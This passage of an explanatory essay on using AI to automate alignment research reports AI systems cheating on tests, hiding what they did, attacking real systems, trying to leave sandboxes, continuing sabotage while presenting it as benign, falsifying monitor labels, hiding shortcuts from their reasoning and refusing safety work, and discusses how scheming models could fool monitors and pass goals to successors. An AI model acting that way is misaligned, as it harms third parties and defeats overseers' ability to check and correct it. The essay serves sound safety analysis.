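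These results give MIRI's complaint about the field some support, but the researchers judged the proposals quickly. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' LessWrong post calculated that they had spent about ten minutes on each one. Some of the disagreement was easy to fix, because in 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the text. Another 23 per cent of the disagreements came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would work in new settings or how future AI systems would behave. These are more serious because an overall safety assessment depends on the same kind of expectation.

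#### What a test with 92 pairs can show

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. With 92 separate pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60 per cent on average, so Fable's result alone is weak evidence of any skill. The effect of longer reasoning adds a little more evidence. Baig and colleagues found that Fable's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer. When it scored each proposal separately, its score rose from 46 to 58 per cent with longer reasoning.

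The lowest-scoring model chose the experts' preferred proposal about 41 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that it prefers worse proposals, because a model guessing at random could easily score that low. The 92 pairs were built from only 50 proposals, so they contain less information than 92 unrelated pairs would.

The test is too small to rank the models, but it can show a large gap between models and experts. A model that really agreed with the experts 77 per cent of the time would be very unlikely to score near 50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance at judging safety proposals, although Baig and colleagues note that they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

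Some of the gap may be easy to close. Many models focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The comparison with people was also somewhat unequal, because the experts had discussed their choices and the models had not. One of the study's researchers agreed in the comments that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

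### Don't other sciences have the same problem?

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies in many fields need to evaluate AI work that has no clear score. They want AI to find cancer treatments, design products and plan business strategies, so they have strong commercial reasons to develop better ways of judging its work. Alignment researchers could borrow those methods. Poor evaluation could also slow capabilities research. An AI might flatter its developers by endorsing their mistaken plan for building AGI, and the company could waste months on it. If evaluation problems slowed capabilities and alignment research equally, they would not cause alignment to fall behind.

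Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring. A company whose training run fails because of an undetected error can try again, but a company that relies on a flawed safety case might not be able to. Capabilities researchers can also check their progress with a score more often than alignment researchers can. And help from other sciences may come too late, because companies may automate AI research first and turn to biology only after they have built much more powerful systems, which would be more likely to scheme.

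AI models already show good judgement in research of this kind. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models could plan experiments on eight open-ended problems typical of AI development. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the results to design the next one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing power needed to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

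This contrasts sharply with TASTE, but the two tests differ in more than their subject. In TasteVal, the model was given the problem and could learn from each result before planning the next experiment, whereas in TASTE it had to choose between proposals without seeing any results. The contrast may therefore be due more to feedback than to any special difficulty of alignment. If so, agents should also be good at planning alignment experiments that have a clear score, as Anthropic's agents were. But an overall safety assessment has no such score before deployment, so agents could speed up development of the next model well before they can help people judge whether it is safe.

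## Does the plan need an AI that is already trustworthy?

An AI that honestly tries to do good alignment research can still mislead people by mistake, but a scheming AI would do so on purpose and choose errors they were unlikely to find. Filan described the first step of OpenAI's superalignment plan as building a "trustworthy" human-level alignment researcher. Critics think this step is most of the problem. Their objection also applies to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose plans include the same step, according to *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*.

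### The circularity objection

In its strongest form, the objection runs as follows:

1. Aligning superintelligence is so hard that an AI could do it only if it were more capable than the best human researchers.
2. An AI that capable could also deceive the people who check its work.
3. People can therefore rely on its solution only if they already have good reason to trust it.
4. To have good reason to trust such an AI, they must already know how to align very capable systems, which is what they wanted its help with.

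Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, the eleventh chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the plan needs an AI that is already trustworthy. They write that an AI with only human ability couldn't solve the alignment problem and would admit that if it were honest. In their view, developers would need an AI that surpasses humanity's geniuses, and you "can't trust an AI like that, before you've solved the alignment problem".

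*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that catching an AI deceiving its developers does not give them a way to stop it. In its example, a young model openly tells its developers that it will betray them once it is more capable. The developers blame warnings about AI in its training data and train it to stop saying such things. The model no longer warns them, but they have no evidence that its aims have changed.

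Deception also weakens the evidence that people get from reading the work itself. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He writes that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", because people do the last piece of alignment work themselves when they create the final automated researcher. Once they step back, the system they started is either aligned with humanity or it isn't. He allows that there might be an exception for an AI that could simulate human beings so faithfully that people would in effect still be contributing, but nobody can build one today. He favours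 getting some help from capable AI, but objects to relying on it for safety after people have left the process, which he calls a "Hail Mary" approach.

Conitzer is right that people can't delegate the decision to delegate. But his point doesn't show how hard that last piece of human work would be. It also applies only to full handoff, and an alignment MVP could do a great deal of research before then.

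Some people also consider the plan reckless for a reason unrelated to deception. A company that expects to need AI's help is admitting that it can't yet solve the problem and doesn't know how hard it is, yet it intends to use an untried method when failure could be catastrophic. This is a good reason not to be confident in the plan, but it is also a reason not to build superintelligence with untested methods that people devised without AI, so it mainly supports delay.

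The circularity objection is weakest where it assumes that trusting one AI requires solving alignment in general. To use an AI's research, people need good reason to trust that particular AI with that particular work. If establishing that trust is much easier than aligning a superintelligence, the plan isn't circular. Yudkowsky and Soares think it isn't much easier, because in their view only an AI beyond human genius would be useful. Their opponents mostly dispute that claim.

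### How much alignment is enough to start?

In *Alignment MVP*, Leike originally answered that the system need only be "sufficiently aligned" for research. Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed this answer in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, his reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

An AI passes what Clymer calls the "god emperor test" if people could give it unlimited power and it would still keep democratic institutions in charge. He thinks most humans would fail, including a seemingly kind friend from college who said that, given the option, he would kill everyone and replace them with matter optimised to experience pleasure. Clymer considers it plausible that ordinary training could produce an AI that passes, but he doesn't think the plan depends on it.

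His lower standard is an AI that reliably follows instructions on machine-learning research tasks that would take a human expert about 12 months. Developers would ask this AI to build a system they could trust with 24-month tasks, then ask that system to build the next. For this to work, building the 24-month system has to be a 12-month task. Clymer suggests two ways in which the weaker AI could supervise the stronger one:

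- **Numbers.** Many copies of the 12-month agent work together to grade one 24-month agent.
- **Known answers.** The 12-month agent collects hard forecasting questions from historical records. It couldn't have answered them itself, but it has the answers and the stronger agent does not.

In this picture, no AI has to align one vastly smarter than itself. No single AI has to surpass humanity's geniuses either, though thousands of one-year agents might do so collectively. Clymer asks whether 1,000 copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over just because there were 1,000 of them.

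Several readers replied that he had assumed what he needed to prove. One thought that an AI people could trust with a year of research would be closer to a solution to alignment than to any existing AI. This reader pointed out that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. Developers can often catch such cheating by checking whether the model changed the tests, but they have no equally simple way to check an argument that a new training method makes models safer. Another reader recalled an early experiment with human feedback, in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball because the human graders couldn't tell the difference. An AI might similarly learn to write arguments about alignment that look right to human graders but are wrong.

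Clymer accepted that people have to align some AI system themselves, but he argued that this system doesn't need to be much smarter than they are, or do much more work than they can evaluate. If it has learned to follow instructions on year-long research tasks, he asked why it wouldn't follow them on similar tasks. It might be scheming, but he saw no reason to be confident of that.

A reader answered with a puzzle about the last digit of 139!, the product of every whole number from 1 to 139. The last digit has to be 0 because one of the numbers being multiplied is 10, but someone who hasn't worked that out might think every digit equally likely. In the same way, Yudkowsky may have found reasoning that settles a question which looks open to everyone else. The reader is right that not knowing the answer doesn't make every answer equally likely. But anyone can check in a few seconds that multiplying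 by 10 gives a last digit of 0, whereas researchers who have studied Yudkowsky's argument for years still disagree about it.

Clymer's reply weakens the objection because it replaces an AI beyond human genius with one that people can still partly check. But developers would still have to make a large leap at the start, from trusting AI with short tasks to trusting it with a year of research. Anthropic's automated researchers worked for only hours or days, on problems where their results could be scored.

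#### Garbage in, garbage out

Yudkowsky asked Clymer a different question in the comments on an earlier post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025). If people can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, how can they train an AI to produce good ones? He imagined a foundation that wrongly believes AGI is decades away and whose judges give prizes to the most reassuring essays. An AI trained on those judgements would learn to reassure the foundation.

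Clymer agreed that training an AI to repeat people's present opinions would fail. He would train it to imitate how reasonable people change their minds in response to evidence, then let it think for much longer than they could. Trained this way, the foundation's AI in Yudkowsky's example might begin with the foundation's views and later abandon them. This is a better target, but the developers still have to recognise good reasoning, which the foundation could not do.

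### What if the first system is scheming?

Bootstrapping "requires that the initial Agent 0 is not scheming", according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. The paper's definition of scheming excludes isolated faults such as reward hacking, so the first agent may still have such faults.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why the first capable research agents might meet this requirement without special effort. To scheme, an AI needs to understand its own situation, make plans and care about long-term results. An AI that spends an afternoon on one experiment doesn't need to share alignment research's long-term goal. In April 2025 Carlsmith also thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He reasoned that if automated researchers arrived soon, developers would probably train them in similar ways. This argument becomes weaker as training methods change.

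Carlsmith has also met people who hold that any AI capable of serious science will scheme by default. Yudkowsky made an argument of this type to Clymer. Clymer had illustrated his plan with an AI that simulates Yudkowsky working for three months and then builds one that simulates him working for six. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to do this would be "over the threshold for where a mind starts reflecting on itself", and would become dangerous. Clymer said that this wouldn't surprise him, and that he thought preventing it was most of the work humans had left to do. They therefore largely agree about where the difficulty lies, but disagree about whether people can overcome it.

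If scheming does arise by default, developers could try to detect it and train it away. Clymer's example is an AI that thinks it will do its six-month tasks honestly and then betray its developers when they ask it to build its successor. Developers might detect such a thought, but a commenter asked what they would do next. If they train the AI until the detector no longer flags scheming, they may have removed the scheming or only taught the AI to hide it, and they can't use the detector to find out which.

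Clymer proposed training against one scheming detector and using a second to check whether the scheming was gone. Leike wanted to keep some tests out of training for much the same reason. The method helps as long as the two detectors don't miss the same kinds of scheming. The second detector also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who keep changing their training until it stops detecting scheming are in effect training against it too. The commenter thought some progress was possible this way, but only with "constant paranoia" about fooling oneself, and Clymer agreed that it would be tricky.

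Carlsmith's last option is to get useful research from AI systems that may well be scheming. He finds this scary and would want it to be temporary.

### How much trust does each kind of work need?

Trust in a research agent can be partial. Redwood Research, in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), expects developers to rely fully on AI for some tasks well before they rely on it for everything. How much they must trust it depends on what they can check and on what happens if that trust is misplaced.

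| Work | What a scheming AI could do | What people can check | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a scored experiment | Game the score, or hide something the score doesn't measure | The score on tests the AI has never seen | Little to believe the score, more to use what the AI made |
| Interpreting the result | Leave out awkward findings, or argue for a convenient explanation | The raw data, and whether the explanation predicts new results | Moderate |
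| Choosing research directions | Steer people away from work that would expose it | Very little, since the missing work doesn't exist | High |
| Certifying a successor | Approve a system that shares its hidden goal | Only the evidence they can gather and follow themselves | Almost complete, once people can't follow the evidence |

Anthropic's experiments show that a scored task requires little trust in the agent doing it. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating and still obtained useful results, because they could discard the suspect methods and test the rest on new benchmarks. But an agent that makes a model less sycophantic also produces training data or a changed model, and a sycophancy score doesn't show what else that data or model contains. Developers can believe the score without trusting the agent, but they need more assurance before they train their next model on its data.

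Interpretation is harder to check if the AI may be hostile. Carlsmith compares checking an employee's work for mistakes and attempts to get a good performance review with checking it for sabotage by someone who wants the company to fail. The second kind of check has to be much stricter. Reviewers in physics and biology have rarely had to deal with many scientists trying to deceive them.

A scheming AI that helps choose research directions can do damage without making a false claim. It can avoid a promising approach that human researchers would have pursued, which Clymer calls sabotage by omission. Reviewers can find nothing wrong in the finished work, because the fault is in what the AI didn't do. Such sabotage mostly delays the research, which makes the "not in time" premise more likely to hold. If developers are going to build the next system by a certain date whatever happens, a scheming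 AI only has to keep the research slow until then.

The plan can become circular when an AI certifies its successor. If people can't judge the evidence that the next system is safe, they can rely on the certificate only as far as they trust the AI that issued it. They need not depend on that trust at the beginning. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents run experiments and search for bad behaviour, while people set the targets and put together the overall safety assessment. Later, the agents invent their own measures and increasingly write the assessments, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

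People may cross from the first stage to the second without deciding to. Clymer imagines a company whose agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, as much work as 5,000 people would do in an eight-hour day. Somebody might still approve each new model, but could not know whether the agents had faked their safety results.

The plan therefore avoids circularity only if people can judge the first important certificate for themselves. They can use AI help, but Carlsmith notes that "on pain of circularity" the help can't come from an alignment MVP they have yet to build. It has to come from weaker systems, or from work they can check. He thinks this is feasible because he expects the job to consist mostly of experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect this.

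For a full handoff, Clymer proposes comparing the agents with the people they would replace. Human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and sometimes collude. If the agents are more capable and more trustworthy than these people, removing the people makes the process safer. By "trustworthy" he means that an AI's behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour afterwards. The comparison is a reasonable way to choose between two sorts of overseer, but it doesn't establish that either is good enough, because an AI could be safer than human overseers and still be unable to align its successor.

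### How one generation could pass on its misalignment

A scheming AI that escaped detection would have a strong reason to interfere with its successor's training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question, based on the fictional scenario AI 2027, in which a model has to choose how to align the AI that will replace it. The misaligned answer is to give the successor the model's own goals while making it appear to follow the official specification. The question is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that any model has done this. But an automated alignment researcher could do it, because its job would include writing training data, rating answers and designing the tests.

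Misalignment could also spread without deliberate sabotage. If one model's ratings are used to train the next, the new model learns to produce whatever the old one rates highly, including answers whose flaws the old model misses. An agent might also develop a subtly flawed training method that is then used on every later generation.

#### The arithmetic of ten generations

Suppose developers build ten generations of AI, each of which helps to certify the next, and each certificate has the same chance of being correct if all the earlier ones were. If that chance is 95 per cent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, the same as for the bootstrapping loop. If it is 99 per cent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

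To be 99 per cent sure of the whole chain, developers would need each certificate to be about 99.9 per cent reliable.

The reliability of a certificate depends on how common scheming is, as well as on how good the tests are. Suppose one system in five is scheming, and the tests pass every safe system and catch 80 per cent of the scheming ones. Out of 100 systems, 80 safe ones and 4 scheming ones pass, so a certificate is correct about 95 per cent of the time. If scheming is instead the normal result of training, and four systems in five are scheming, the same tests pass 20 safe systems and 16 scheming ones, and a certificate is correct only about 56 per cent of the time. It therefore matters a great deal whether Carlsmith or Yudkowsky is right about what happens by default.

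#### Why the certificates are not independent

In practice the certificates would share methods, so they would tend to be right or wrong together. Multiplying 0.95 by itself ignores this, because it treats the certificates as independent. If each of the ten has a 95 per cent chance of being correct overall, the chance that they all are could be anything from 50 per cent, if no two ever fail together, to 95 per cent, if they always do. Shared methods can therefore make it more likely that every certificate is correct. But when a chain with shared methods fails, it may fail at the first generation, with every later check missing the problem for the same reason.

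The odds may also get worse as the systems become more capable. If the first certificate is 99 per cent reliable and reliability falls by one percentage point with each later one, to 90 per cent for the tenth, the chance that all ten are correct is about 57 per cent. Most of the risk comes from the last five.

Clymer hopes to keep the odds of success high by making each step small, but smaller steps mean more steps. One large step with a 90 per cent chance of success is as good as two half-sized steps with a chance of about 95 per cent each, so dividing a step in two helps only if it cuts the risk at each step by more than about half. That is plausible if AI systems mostly fail when they face something very unlike their training. It is less plausible if they fail because they are scheming, since a scheming AI can wait for whichever step suits it.

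#### Can later generations repair the damage?

In the arithmetic so far, a chain never recovers from an error. Clymer thinks it might, and compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. The ball rolls back after a small push, just as a chain can recover from a small error if the agents notice and fix it. A large enough error is like a push that sends the ball over the edge.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Keep the 95 per cent chance that an aligned generation produces another aligned one, and add a chance that a misaligned generation is followed by an aligned one:

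| Chance of repair at each generation | Chance that the tenth generation is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 91% |

These figures assume that no misaligned generation does irreversible harm before somebody repairs the fault.

Anthropic has described a procedure for attempting the repair during training. Researchers audit the model at several points. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans. This should work well on faults that a model isn't trying to hide, but each new attempt also gives a scheming model another chance to get past the audits.

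The agents could check one another too, but only if they don't all go wrong at once. Clymer warns that a persuasive philosophical argument might spread through a population of identical agents and change all their values, whereas human overseers would have noticed it and stepped in. He therefore requires that the agents' failures be no more correlated with one another than with human failures, which is a demanding condition for copies of a single model.

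Redwood Research uses the term "Basin of Good Deference" for a good enough starting point, where AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Its essay puts their chance of managing the risks that follow at perhaps more than 90 per cent, even with a lead of only about a month over other dangers, such as rival AI projects. But Redwood is unsure how hard the basin would be to reach, and the essay mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming. If the first system is scheming, it has every reason to make repair as unlikely as it can.

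## How trustworthy are the AI systems that would do the work?

People who tested the leading AI models in 2026 found a good deal of cheating and some serious recklessness, but little sign of scheming. Cheating and reckless agents are still trying to finish their task, even at other people's expense, whereas a scheming agent would have a hidden goal and so a reason to behave well wherever people were likely to look. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, in April 2026 Anthropic described the bad behaviour of its model Claude Mythos Preview as attempts to do the user's task by unwanted means, "rather than attempts to achieve any unrelated hidden goal".

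### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The most recent figures on cheating come from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. Gray Swan gave ordinary tasks to agents built on 20 models and measured how often they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

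| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low rates at the top are good news for automated research, since a company can choose which model to use. But Clymer's imagined company, whose agents finish 10,000 research tasks a day, would still get about 80 cheated results a day at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and about 410 at Fable 5.2's. Real research may offer more or fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. People could manage either number by retesting the important results, because a trick that raises one score often fails on a different test.

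Cheating was much more common in cybersecurity tests earlier in the year. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent legitimately. A strict warning that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. However, four models cheated more after a warning.

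Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a July study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when the testers asked. UK AISI had an AI monitor read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions. The institute treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Research supervisors would likewise need the record of what an agent did as well as the agent's own account.

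### Do teams of agents behave worse?

In both of Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers, agents could see one another's results. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Anthropic, April 2026) found that teams of agents working toward a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A safety test on a single agent may therefore overstate how safe a research team built from copies of it would be.

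One reason may be that agents copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. When agents that had seen a successful cheat moved on to new problems, 70 per cent cheated again, even though the shared record for those problems was empty.

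After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest.

A low individual rate of cheating is therefore less reassuring in a team. If nine agents each have a 4 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is about 31 per cent, and the others then see the trick on a shared forum. People who run such teams should probably delete cheats from the forum instead of leaving them up with a warning label. Vaid's results suggest this precaution, and the 2 per cent rate among agents without a cheating neighbour suggests it could work well.

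### Recklessness in real systems

Two investigations in autumn 2026 dealt with more serious behaviour, most of it by Claude Mythos 5, which has since had two successors from Anthropic. In July, the UK AISI tested the model's hacking skills on a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

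*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The study found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

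Anthropic had assessed four other incidents in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test, and the models broke into real systems. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers re-ran the model from partway through the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, it admitted possible harm more often but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous.

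In these incidents, Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It found no attempt to conceal what the models had done, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. A search of about 481 million other transcripts turned up no other case as serious. One model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued when researchers re-ran the episode.

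The finding of no concealment applies only to those four incidents. In the UK test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to deceive an outsider, and AISI wrote of "potentially deceptive behaviors", according to The Record. But the deception served the hacking exercise the testers had set, and neither investigation found that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

Biased reasoning threatens an automated alignment researcher's work more directly than attacks by the AI do. The AI would rarely need to attack anything, and people could keep it off the internet, but a scientist who explains away unwelcome evidence will reach wrong conclusions without meaning to deceive anyone. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes late in training. In roughly a tenth of the flagged episodes, the model couldn't work out why something had failed and dismissed the failure.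 In about two fifths, it broke a rule because it expected the tests wouldn't check for that.

#### Have newer models improved?

Anthropic tested newer models in simulated situations based on its own incidents and on others that companies had disclosed:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took severely harmful action in a copy of the hacking exercise | about 80% | about 30% | about 30% |
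| Tried to leave its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Average biased-reasoning score, from 1 (best) to 10 | about 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The improvement in biased reasoning is encouraging partly because Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained these models, so it had not aimed its training at this measure. More alignment training also reduced biased reasoning. But 30 per cent is a high rate for severely harmful actions, even in a simulation.

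Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports released with new models, help show what such testing can miss. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's, and the model had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to hidden instructions. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Those audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that biased reasoning still occurs, though much less often than in older models.

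### Would the models sabotage safety research?

Some of the most reassuring results come from tests for deliberate sabotage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. In rare cases during training, it did try to game its grading, which is cheating but not evidence of a hidden goal.

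UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports the test closest to the job of an automated alignment researcher. AISI placed four Claude models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company. In some scenarios, the project threatened the model's own continued operation. AISI found no case of a model starting to sabotage the research unprompted. Earlier models often refused to help with safety work, but the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never did.

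AISI then gave each model the record of a task that an agent had already begun to sabotage, and had the model continue the task. Opus 4.7 never actively continued the sabotage. Opus 4.6 did so in 3 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 7 per cent. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage after reading reasoning about it, it presented its work as benign in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for the two 4.6 models. This situation is artificial, but research agents do take over one another's unfinished work, and a single compromised agent could do more damage if later agents sometimes continued its sabotage.

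Less favourable evidence came in July 2026 from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which presents four case studies of models from several developers. Anthropic found models sabotaging code and falsifying the labels for an AI monitor, among other behaviours. Case studies don't show how often models behave this way, but false labels could be especially harmful in alignment research, because developers use labels to train the systems that monitor other models.

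### Why good test results are hard to read

A model that sabotaged 1 per cent of such tasks would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through AISI's 297 scenarios once without being caught. The clean result is therefore good evidence against frequent sabotage, if models behave in the test as they would at work. AISI could not establish that they do. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use. This doesn't show that they used that ability to decide how to behave, but a scheming model could use it to pass every scenario.

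Models can also look worse than they are when they know they are being tested. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because models also claim to be in a simulation when they are not. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

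*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard tests also failed to distinguish commercial models from some that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. More specific tests can do better. In one such test, a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat carried out a simulated attack on Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

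#### Models that learn to please their grader

A model can do well on honesty tests without valuing honesty if it has learned to do whatever earns reward from its grader, the program or AI model that scores answers in reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this tendency.

They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and made two copies of each. One copy read invented documents in which graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the two preferences. The measure is

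grader gap = (compact loops when the grader rewards them) − (compact loops when the grader rewards ordinary ones).

If a model writes compact loops 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that always obeyed the leadership would have a gap of minus 100.

The gap grew over the training run, so later versions sided more with the grader. The same shift appeared in one test of honesty, where a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded than was true of the early version.

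These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the experiment is weak evidence of how honest a released model is. It suggests that training meant to make models more capable can also push them toward pleasing graders. A research agent with this habit would report a failed experiment honestly as long as it expected honesty to score well. It could behave differently on work it believed nobody would grade, so its honesty in tests would be a poor guide to its honesty in the rest of its work.

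#### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers can look for such motives in a model's written reasoning, but training can make this evidence less reliable. Google's October report describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

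Written reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the September assessment, because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only what had happened, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Newer Anthropic monitors, built to block sandbox escapes as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

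### The models nobody outside can test

The most advanced alignment research would probably use unreleased models, which may be less trustworthy than those on Gray Swan's list. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision is evidence that a newer model can be less aligned and that a company will sometimes give up a release because of its tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

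Later that month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report describes employees' fears and gives no measurements that outsiders could compare with those of released models, but these employees have unusual access. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but the same models would still do research inside the company. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

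People see very little of what internal agents do. AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that those 50 are at most one in a million of all transcripts.

### What could people delegate now?

Current models are trustworthy enough to run scored experiments, if people keep a final test that the agents never see and run the work in a closed environment. These precautions can catch or contain most of the misbehaviour that researchers have measured. Agents can also search other models for faults, because people can confirm a reported fault by reproducing it. A report that an agent found no faults is much less trustworthy. So are labels that an agent writes for a monitor, unless people mix in examples whose correct labels they already know.

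Agents can also draft interpretations of experiments, but their reasoning can be biased, so it is unsafe to accept the drafts unchecked. The result with Anthropic's monitor suggests that a second reviewer, human or AI, should examine the raw data without having read the first agent's explanation. This takes longer than accepting the draft, and it can fail if the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots.

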